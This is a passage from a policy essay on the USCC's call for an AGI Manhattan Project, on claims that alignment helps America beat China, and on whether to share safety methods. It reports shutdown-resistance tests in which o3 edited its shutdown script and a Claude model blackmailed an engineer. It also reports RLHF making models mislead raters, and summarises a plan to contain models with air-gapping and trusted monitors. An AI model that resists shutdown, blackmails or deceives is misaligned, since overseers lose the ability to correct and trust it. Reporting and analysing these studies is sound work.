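The recommendation does not mention alignment, safety or loss of control. The chapter behind it has about 25 pages on AI, which cover chips, cloud computing, data, talent, military uses and robots, but nothing about aligning AI systems or losing control of them. AGI is barely mentioned, and the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the term appears only where the commissioners recommend racing to build it.

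The chapter does use the words "alignment" and "safety", but with other meanings. The commissioners use "alignment" for the Chinese Communist Party's efforts to bring scientific research into line with its priorities. They discuss "AI safety" mainly in a box on diplomacy, which lists the Bletchley summit, an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risks, and a closed meeting in Geneva the following May. The USCC considered China's participation superficial because Beijing would not make firm commitments to limit military AI. The commissioners treat safety as a diplomatic issue with China and don't ask whether an American system might be unsafe.

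The chapter's most detailed account of a government testing how a model behaves is about Chinese censorship. China's internet regulator requires companies to go through a security review and prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers. They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. This is an alignment test in the narrow sense, since it checks whether the model reliably does what the state intends. The USCC treats it as a handicap that could make Chinese models worse. That may be right about censorship, but the commissioners don't consider what Americans should test for before using a system that outperforms the best human minds.

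The USCC comes closest to the subject of alignment when it discusses China's army. It reports that Chinese officers might hesitate to rely on AI because a system without data from real wars could give false assessments, and because they can't see how its algorithms reach their conclusions. Experts in both countries also fear that AI could push commanders into hasty decisions during a crisis. This is a modest version of the claim that a country has to align its systems to win, since officers may not use a weapon they don't trust. The commissioners apply it to Chinese command systems, not to an American AGI.

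Much of this material came from a February 2024 hearing, transcribed in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The nine witnesses came from think tanks, a law firm, two technology companies and a commission on biotechnology, and none worked for a company trying to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-led the hearing, opened it by arguing that mere parity with China would mean the West was losing and that "technology dominance should be our north star".

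Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had the most to say about safety. He wanted the Pentagon to test military AI thoroughly, and noted that it was still working out how to test systems that keep changing as they learn. A test of a newly finished system may not reveal much about how it will behave a year later. In his written testimony to the USCC, he suggested that if a model was opaque, Chinese commanders might be "reluctant to trust it for fear that they do not control its actions". He also supported talks with China on military AI but had low expectations for them. The two sides might compare testing methods or agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but he thought a verifiable arms control agreement was perhaps decades away.

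Stokes's advice about testing was sensible for the drones, targeting software and command systems he was discussing. Nine months later, the Commission recommended something far more powerful without including even that advice.

### Kuiken's answer

An Axios interviewer told Kuiken that some people thought AGI could be dangerous because humans might lose control of it, and asked how the Commission had factored this in and whether he thought the concern was real. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the United States government had the capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues".

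The first part of his reply answers a question about misuse. If two governments can each build a system that obeys them, it makes sense to ask which one you would rather see in charge. But if the government that built a system loses control of it, American democracy isn't in charge of it either. In the second part he acknowledges that there are risks, and Axios had edited what was already a short interview. But he left the risks for later, and a recommendation to race doesn't require anyone to stop and discuss them at any point.

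In the same interview, Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios he didn't think the Trump administration was completely opposed to regulating AI as the technology developed. He said he would worry more if America were complacent while "China surged ahead".

Neither man argued, as Aschenbrenner did, that a long lead would allow time for safety work. Kuiken wanted America to move first and treated safety as something to deal with along the way.

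The original Manhattan Project is a better precedent on this point than the Commission's version of it. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it almost certainly couldn't. Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would not have gone ahead had the odds been worse than about three in a million. He may have remembered the threshold as more precise than it was. Still, the physicists treated one kind of catastrophe as a reason to stop, even though they believed they were racing Nazi Germany. They could do the calculation because they understood the reactions. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligent system, which makes a condition of this kind more important but much harder to write.

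### Would a government project make alignment easier?

The Commission's contracts would have given the government little control over how companies built AGI. A more thorough project might do better, and the best reason to want one is coordination. As Aschenbrenner argued, such a project would end the competition between American labs that keeps any one of them from pausing, leaving only competition from abroad. It could also pool the labs' alignment researchers, let them study the most capable models, and guarantee them a share of computing power by law. A law would be harder to ignore than OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

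All of this depends on the project's managers wanting to slow down, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for hurrying. The work continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left over it. A project that Congress sets up for "racing to and acquiring" AGI would start with the same inclination to keep racing.

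A government can also coordinate a slowdown without running a project. A law requiring every lab to pass the same safety test before training a larger model would remove much of the competitive pressure between American companies, because their rivals would have to wait too. This would be clumsier than a single chain of command, but it wouldn't require merging the companies.

Security is the other common argument for a national project, and Aschenbrenner relied on it heavily. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined how to protect such a project and found that existing data centres were badly exposed. One kind of attack, costing about $20,000, could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. Many important components also come from China. A government that took over the labs and their data centres would inherit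 these weaknesses and would need years to rebuild much of the hardware. Secrecy alone wouldn't be enough either, since Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded places in America.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought weighed these arguments. They doubted that a single project would clearly improve security, since it might have better defences but would also attract more determined attacks. They were also unsure about its effect on racing, because merging the Western labs would end the race between them but might make the race with China worse. They were much more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and mainly for that reason their best guess was that centralising would be a mistake.

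Their worry about power doesn't go away if alignment succeeds, because a small group in charge of the only superintelligence would be more powerful if the system obeyed them. With several projects, staff at one lab could at least notice what another was doing and have the means to resist it. Supporters of a government project reply that a president answers to voters and Congress, while a chief executive answers to a board and shareholders. This is a good point in principle, but secrecy weakens that accountability. When Harry Truman, as a senator, tried to investigate spending on the Manhattan Project, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the inquiry, and he learned what the project was making only after he became president.

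Secrecy would also harm alignment research. Several companies now have their own safety teams, which disagree about methods and can find mistakes in each other's published work. Researchers who lose faith in their employer can join a competitor or start one, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. A single project would probably settle on one approach, and outsiders might not have enough access to find any flaw in it. The experiment in which RLHF taught models to mislead their raters was led by two researchers, one at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the other at Berkeley. A classified American programme could not have run it with that team. A project could avoid some of this harm by publishing its alignment work and classifying the rest, but the two are hard to separate when a method for controlling models also makes them more useful.

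The last objection is that a national project would provoke China. The chapter on AI contains some evidence for this, though the commissioners don't use it that way. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo beat China's top player at the board game Go, and Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Two months later, as the USCC recounts, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials must have started drafting it before the match, so the defeat can't explain the plan by itself. But if losing at Go could help mobilise a government, an announced American programme to reach AGI first would presumably do more. Stokes told the USCC that Chinese experts fear American AI could find and target their nuclear forces, and that this might be one reason China is building more warheads.

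A government project seems likely to help with alignment only if its rules require it to. It needs a test that can stop the work, someone with the authority to apply that test, and outsiders who can see the results. The Commission asked for none of these, so its version would risk provoking China without making a pause any easier.

### What the government did instead

As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known government programme to build AGI, and private companies still build the most capable models. Since the recommendation, officials have produced a research agenda, a science programme, a set of voluntary commitments and several bills. None of the measures in force requires progress on alignment before development can proceed.

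The Commission seems to have dropped the proposal. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which its twelve members again approved unanimously, has 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as the most important. Nine of those ten are public, and none repeats the call for an AGI programme. The tenth is classified and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it may well deal with AI, but outsiders can't tell what it contains.

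The public recommendations on AI are about keeping chips away from China. The commissioners want the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in advanced chips, so that officials can tell when someone diverts them. They also want to replace sales of the best exportable chips with rentals. Chinese customers would use the chips over the internet, and the cloud company would have to verify their identities and report suspicious behaviour. The government could cut off access. The 2024 report had described Chinese companies getting round the export rules by renting computing power abroad. Under the proposal, such rentals would be licensed and officials could monitor them.

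In 2024 the USCC's commissioners wanted to speed up American progress. Their 2025 recommendations put more weight on slowing China down, which also lengthens a US lead, but they still don't mention using that lead for safety work. The commissioners set a national goal and deadline for quantum technology rather than AGI, asking Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" target for 2030. They justify the target by presuming that China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work. Aschenbrenner similarly planned for an all-out Chinese AGI effort before he had evidence of one.

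The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of it is about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. A short section covers control, robustness and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), which are all parts of alignment research or close to it. The plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

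The plan's reason for the research is that even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a cautious form of the claim that America has to align its systems in order to win, since the White House wanted to understand models better so that the armed forces could use them more. But the plan treats the research as something to do alongside the race, so a company can build its next model while DARPA is studying the problem, even if nobody understands the models it already has.

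The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study where advanced AI was heading, including towards AGI, and how the department should adopt and oversee it. The committee reports its findings, but no programme has to wait for them.

The Genesis Mission looks most like the Commission's idea. President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project in a November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. He directed the Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of that project, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to show that the platform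 worked on at least one problem.

The order adopts the Commission's comparison but doesn't set AGI as a goal. The mission aims at faster science. The order covers security in some detail, including who may use the platform and how to protect the data, but it has no alignment test, and the Commission left out alignment too. That may be reasonable for a model that predicts the properties of an alloy, because a laboratory can check the prediction. It would be less reasonable if the agents became general enough to plan research by themselves, and the order has no provision for that change.

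Two measures from autumn 2026 have "Super Intelligence" in their names, but neither is specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. On 4 October, he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, without changing the legal definition, so the term could cover a system as simple as a spam filter.

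The Accord's commitments are voluntary, but they now have deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

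An outside auditor could be useful for alignment, particularly one with access to unreleased models that a company uses internally. A safety team is a weaker guarantee, as OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team showed. The January standards could fix this by specifying what a safety team must be able to do, or what a company must do when an audit goes badly. Currently, nothing in the Accord requires a company to stop training or withhold a model because its safety team or auditor is worried.

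Only the bills in Congress would create anything like a condition, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

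An obedient model can still be dangerous, so blocking dangerous models isn't quite the same as requiring aligned ones. Approval under the MONITOR Act would depend on alignment only if the regulator decided to test for it. A rule about releases could also apply too late, because in an intelligence explosion the dangerous months could pass inside the lab before the model was released.

The SAFE AI Act fits that scenario much better. Evaluators inside a company could see what its unreleased models were doing, liability for unintended actions bears directly on misalignment, and a limit on capability growth would give the US its first legal power to slow an intelligence explosion. The bill has one Republican backer so far. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. By then, on the slower of Aschenbrenner's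 two timetables, AI systems would be doing more than 90% of AI research.

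## Who else made alignment a means of winning, and in what sense?

Between 2024 and 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, President Joe Biden and a company selling alignment research to the government all tied alignment to American success, as Aschenbrenner did. But they meant different things by success, so a policy can meet one of their standards and fail another.

Aschenbrenner mostly treats alignment as work that slows a country down, and a lead gives it time to do that work. Success means finishing the safety work before a rival catches up. If the leading country does that work, everyone benefits, including people in China, because a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger them too.

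Other writers treat alignment as obedience, the property that makes a powerful system usable. For them, success means that the system reliably carries out its owner's orders, which mainly benefits the owner. Still others care about loyalty to a country's political values. They define success as democracies controlling the most powerful AI, or the AI itself having democratic values. This benefits people who hold such values or live under governments that respect them.

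### A cost that a lead pays for

Alignment researchers call this cost the alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and reducing it through research. In these terms, Aschenbrenner's lead over China is a way of paying the tax.

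Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, arrived at a similar position in two steps. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

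This is close to the deal that Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China, but Amodei's essay was mainly about the good that AI could do, and his account of the entente did not include using the lead for alignment. (The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the whole strategy, as Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, puts it, as "against US national security interests".)

In January 2026, Amodei argued in "The Adolescence of Technology" that keeping chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. By September he had written another essay, titled "We Must Pace the Frontier".

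But a buffer between countries doesn't by itself slow any company down, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted a government project. Anyone who wants the buffer without the project needs some other way to make American companies slow down together.

It also matters how much safety measures would slow American AI development. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. Aschenbrenner had in mind a delay of six months or a large share of a lab's computing power. Both estimates can be right, since the smaller one covers rules that people were already proposing and the larger one covers an emergency during an intelligence explosion. A politician therefore can't use the larger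 estimate as an argument against the proposed rules.

### Obedience as an advantage

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, made the plainest statement of the claim that America has to align its systems to win. Its *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* compared misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. Such a system, if asked to build power plants, may take most of the electricity for itself. The group concluded that it wouldn't matter if China "beats" America to a misaligned system, because the system would weaken its inventors.

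Misalignment may well deny China a victory, but Americans would not necessarily be safe. In the group's other example, a system asked to design a bioweapon releases a plague in its own country. If that happened in China, the plague would not stay there.

Biden made a milder version official policy in October 2024, a month before the USCC called for its Manhattan Project. Biden (2024) wrote in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that the country "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". He considered the ability to test AI systems essential to preserving American leadership, so leading included safety. His definition of AI safety covered accidents and unintended behaviour as well as misuse.

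The memorandum gave the government's AI Safety Institute 180 days to try to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Biden also told eight agencies to prioritize safety research, and suggested work on interpretability and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how software behaves.

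A government that did all of this would know much more about whether it could rely on its AI. But companies had to agree to the tests, and Biden didn't tell anyone to stop if the results were bad. He did not discuss superintelligence. He also didn't separate the different meanings of success. He warned that losing America's technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", as if keeping it would protect all three. Three months later Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum.

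### Rosenblatt's case for public money

Judd Rosenblatt turned the argument about obedience into a case for public spending. He runs AE Studio, a company that builds AI products for clients and does alignment research. His Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (Rosenblatt, 2025), began with evidence that models resist control. Palisade Research, a non-profit lab, gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it off. The model edited the script to prevent this in 79 of 100 trials, and still did so 7% of the time when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a test by Anthropic, a Claude model read fictitious emails revealing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time.

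Rosenblatt's statement that o3 had rewritten "its own code" exaggerates the result, since the model had edited a separate script. Still, a system that sometimes disables its off switch after being told not to is plainly not obedient.

He then argued that fixing this would bring a competitive advantage. RLHF was originally an alignment technique, and it turned a capable but hard-to-control language model into ChatGPT. He estimated that this added trillions of dollars to the value of AI. He predicted that the country that learned to keep its systems aligned would have AI that "fights for its interests with mechanical precision", and that whoever found the next breakthrough would dominate the AI economy. He wanted Washington and private companies to race to fund the research.

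To show that China already understood this, Rosenblatt wrote that in January 2025 it had announced an $8.2 billion fund for centralised research on AI control. The amount and date match China's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has about 60 billion yuan to invest in the AI industry as a whole. If that is the fund he meant, he was wrong about its purpose, and it cannot serve as his best evidence that China is racing for alignment.

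Rosenblatt (2025) had made the argument about three months earlier in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which compared alignment to the design of the F-16. The plane's advocates insisted on a light, agile fighter when most of the air force wanted something heavier, and the constraint turned out to be an advantage. He suggested that the government offer grants, computing power or preferential contracts to companies that adopted the best alignment methods. He also wanted data centres on federal land to reserve part of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research. A version for an AI safety forum, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, made much the same case with a comparison its readers would presumably prefer.

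AE Studio was still making the case in late 2026, when its website called alignment "a national asset" and promised that a nation with aligned AI would have systems "it can trust with the mission". Three procurement marketplaces for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have rated its work "awardable", which makes it eligible for a contract but doesn't guarantee one. The Pentagon's listing is for a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. Methods of this kind train a model so that chosen knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, is stored in a separate part that the developer can switch off.

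Rosenblatt's company lists a July 2026 Wall Street Journal piece that also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* (2026). According to the standfirst, alignment "improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge", so the reader need not choose between safety and winning. Rosenblatt's company would benefit if the government agreed, much as Aschenbrenner's fund would benefit if investors believed in AGI. These interests are a reason to check the central claim, though they don't make either of them wrong.

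### Does obedience make AI more useful?

So far, alignment training has made models more useful. The best evidence is a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used RLHF to train versions of GPT-3, an earlier language model, to do what users asked. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the trained one about 85% of the time, or 71% if the researchers first gave the original some examples to imitate.

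The 71% is probably where Rosenblatt got his claim that aligned AI does real-world tasks better "more than 70% of the time", but Ouyang and colleagues measured whether people liked the answers. They also found that the training, though it is the favourite example of alignment making AI more useful, made the model worse at some standard language tests. This alignment tax was small, and they had to mix in some of the original training to limit it.

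Rosenblatt's essay from February 2025 lists ten other studies in which alignment techniques also improved performance. Several of them are only loosely about alignment. In one, a model solves more planning problems by writing many candidate plans, combining the best parts and refining them. This method would work just as well for a system with terrible goals. Another study is about reducing the alignment tax of RLHF, which is useful work but little evidence that the tax doesn't exist.

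*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, draws on a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers and reports that about 65% of them disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. That view is sensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that alignment makes AI more capable on balance. Someone can believe that alignment and capabilities sometimes advance together and still expect the hardest parts of alignment to take a lot of resources.

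RLHF is also an odd model for future alignment work. Wen and colleagues found that it could make a system better at persuading people of wrong answers, and a product may sell well because it pleases its users. AE Studio itself now says that RLHF and similar methods shape a model's behaviour without aligning "the model underneath". If that is right, RLHF created a huge commercial advantage without solving the problem that Rosenblatt wants public money for.

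No government had to pay OpenAI to use RLHF, because a model that follows instructions is a better product. If most alignment research were like this, companies would fund it without a subsidy. Public money would be most valuable for work that burdens the developer but protects everyone else, and a programme limited to "capability-friendly" research would leave that work out. Rosenblatt's best answer is that companies avoid unusual, risky ideas even when the payoff could be large, which is why governments have agencies like DARPA. This is a reasonable argument for a research programme, but it doesn't show that the ideas that succeed will also improve performance.

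*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a further danger, which it calls the "dangerous valley". Making a system somewhat more aligned can make it safe enough for its developer to want to deploy, but not for society to benefit. This might easily happen in an army. Generals who won't use a drone swarm that ignores orders every week might use one that ignores orders once in ten years, and that one failure could start a war.

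The same paper uses the term "bad principal problem" for the opposite case, in which alignment works perfectly but the AI's owner is the problem. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. Obedience makes AI a better weapon, so Americans would be in more danger if Beijing had an obedient superintelligence than if it had an unreliable one, and people in China could say the same about Washington.

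### Loyalty to democratic values

One response is to make sure that the right countries own the AI. Sam Altman argued for this in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024, a month after "Situational Awareness". He described a choice between a world in which America and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. In a passage that OODA Loop (2024) reprinted, he feared that authoritarian regimes with a lead would make foreign companies hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build better cyberweapons.

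A perfectly obedient AI could do all of these things for a bad government. Altman proposed better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, rules for selling AI abroad, and new international institutions. Only the institutions had much to do with safety, and he again mentioned something like the IAEA as one possible model. In May 2023 he had imagined a project that the world's major governments might join, but now he wanted a coalition led by the United States.

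The Center for AI Policy replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought the op-ed fell short and wanted Congress to act on safety. Altman's argument also suited OpenAI, which needed data centres and electricity. Like Kuiken's reply to Axios, Altman's case for "democratic AI" was mainly about who should own the system, and it left the question of alignment open.

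A more ambitious idea is that the AI itself will favour free societies. Cameron Berg, who directs a non-profit that studies AI cognition, makes the fullest case for it in *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed. Language models learn to predict human writing, which is full of arguments and evidence, and Berg thinks this gives them a habit of free inquiry. Chinese companies then have to suppress that habit to pass the refusal tests that the USCC described. He argues that the suppression is superficial, because a team in Europe removed the censorship from a version of DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model, and found that it then answered freely.

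Berg also describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and Princeton found that Chinese models sometimes make things up on sensitive subjects. One model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Berg concludes that you can't build a mind that reasons well about everything except what the Party forbids.

The study seems to suggest the opposite. By Berg's account, the gap between Chinese and Western models narrowed on less sensitive questions. He takes this as proof that censorship caused the gap, which is plausible, but it also suggests that the damage is mostly limited to the topics being censored. A model that gives false answers about Liu Xiaobo may still be good at designing missiles. Rosenblatt even used a Chinese model as an example of alignment helping performance, noting that Baidu's Ernie, which follows "core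 socialist values", had reportedly beaten ChatGPT on some Chinese-language tasks.

The European team removed DeepSeek's censorship easily, which isn't much comfort to democracies either. If a little further training can remove the Party's values, it can probably remove other values too, including any an American company has added. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can do that training.

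### Aligned to whom?

The United States has had its own dispute over whose wishes an American model should follow. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets officials keep a supplier out of government systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

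The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

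The government understandably worries that commanders can't rely on a system that might refuse an order during a battle because the company that made it disapproves. Anthropic's chief executive, unlike the president who commands the armed forces, is not elected. Biden's memorandum had also required that military AI respect the president's authority as commander in chief.

But alignment research produces the ability to influence a model. A company that gets better at giving its models stable intentions also gets better at giving them intentions that a customer dislikes. By the government's reasoning, progress in alignment could make a developer look more dangerous, unless the developer agreed to align its models with whatever the customer wanted. A model trained that way would follow military orders more reliably, but it would also be more likely to help a president spy on political opponents.

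Amodei's position follows fairly directly from his earlier writing about democracies. In his January essay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He wanted democracies to win, with limits on what they could do with the victory. But a private company was trying to set those limits. The lawyer Preston Byrne addresses this problem in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), objecting to Amodei's September essay that one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its model weights. That would take control away from Anthropic, but it would also give the model to China.

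A law that said which military and surveillance uses were forbidden would be better than leaving the final decision to the company's chief executive or a general. The company could then align its model with the law. Without such a law, an "aligned" model is one that follows the wishes of whichever side wins the contract dispute.

### Should America share its methods with China?

If alignment is an advantage, there is an obvious case for keeping alignment research secret. Rosenblatt's two articles differ on this. In February 2025 he wanted researchers to share partial results openly, because the whole field would benefit. In June he promised that whoever made the next breakthrough would "corner the alignment market".

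Whether to share alignment methods with China depends on what alignment is for. Someone who mainly fears an uncontrolled superintelligence should want China to have every method that would prevent one, while someone who fears an obedient Chinese superintelligence would see sharing those methods as military aid. A technique that makes a model loyal to democratic values would probably work just as well for the Chinese Communist Party's values, so sharing it wouldn't spread democracy.

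American officials faced a similar dilemma with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting warheads with permissive action links, locks that prevent a detonation unless someone enters the right code. A Soviet bomb that went off by accident, or on the orders of a rogue officer, could have started a nuclear war, so the United States had good reason to want the Soviets to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. But in the early 1990s the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China, partly because it might reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but held back the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American device might contain a hidden off switch.

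Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this history in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that whether a government can help a rival depends on the technology as well as on political will. A speech can convey a simple idea, such as a coded lock. More complex safety systems require know-how that engineers must teach in person, and teaching it brings them close to the secrets of the weapon. Such help requires trust between scientists, which American and Russian weapons laboratories built in the 1990s.

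Alignment involves both kinds of knowledge. Anyone can read how RLHF works, but making it work well on the largest models takes experience that companies keep to themselves. The nuclear comparison is weakest on how safety affects capability. RLHF made language models far more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, though it may make a government more willing to deploy one.

That is the main argument against sharing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concedes that withholding an insight may only delay its discovery in China. But a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the top labs sped up greatly. RAND considers it safer to discuss nontechnical subjects, such as how each country manages risk and where to draw "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The two sides could also compare if-then commitments, promises to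 adopt particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular ability.

The case for closer cooperation starts from the fact that accidents and crimes cross borders. Knight and Singer (2026) point out in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in Foreign Affairs, that someone in either country could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, and that neither country would benefit from a catastrophe caused by the other's model. A commentary published by LawAI goes much further and proposes OpenSeek, a joint laboratory that would hire the best researchers from both countries. OpenSeek's supporters would welcome leaks between the two sides. That makes sense if the rivals need to progress together, but it would give away the lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to use for safety.

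China might not want the help, either. Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Pakistan had a similar worry about the off switch. Thorbecke suggests a more modest goal, that each government learn what the other fears and how it is responding.

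That goal is compatible with sharing some technical work. A test that catches a model deceiving its overseers, or evidence that a common training method makes deception worse, gives a rival a reason to be careful without doing much to improve its systems. America could publish such results and withhold the training methods that mainly make models more capable. It is harder to decide whether to share methods that improve both alignment and capability, which AE Studio thinks are the only alignment methods that will last. If it is right, America would lose the most by sharing them, but Chinese companies would also have the strongest commercial reasons to discover them without American help.

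## Can alignment be solved at the speed of a race?

A lead over China gives researchers time to work on alignment, but this only helps if they can finish before the time runs out. Aschenbrenner is confident that the problem is solvable, but he is much more nervous about the schedule, because he expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work during the same year or so in which other AI systems are making AI far more capable.

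### The plan

His goals are fairly modest. In "Situational Awareness" he wants developers to be able to impose side constraints on a powerful system, such as not lying, not breaking the law and not copying itself out of the data centre. His example is a model that learns by trial and error to run a business. Fraud sometimes makes money, so the training will reinforce fraud unless somebody notices and penalises it. People can do that while they still understand what the model is doing. Aschenbrenner's plan is for the period after that:

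1. People align the first systems that can automate AI research. These systems will already be superhuman at some things, because by the time a model's worst skill matches a human researcher's, its best skills will be far ahead. Aschenbrenner compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. Supervising a true superintelligence would be like giving the job to a first-grader.
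2. Once people trust these systems, the lab puts millions of copies to work on alignment research, with a large fraction of its computing power if necessary.
3. The copies work out how to align a more capable generation, which then helps to align its own successor. Before each tenfold increase in effective compute, the lab needs "extremely high confidence" that its methods will still work.
4. Throughout, the lab prepares for alignment to fail. It keeps the models in a data centre cut off from the internet, has weaker but more trusted models watch the stronger ones, and leaves biology and chemistry out of the training where it can.

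Aschenbrenner thinks there is a reasonable chance of aligning the first, somewhat superhuman systems this way. He worries more about the later generations. He expected about five tenfold increases in a year during an intelligence explosion, which leaves roughly ten weeks to reach extremely high confidence in alignment each time. He calls the approach "muddling through" and concedes in a footnote that, given the stakes, it is in some sense a terrible plan.

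### A weak teacher and a strong student

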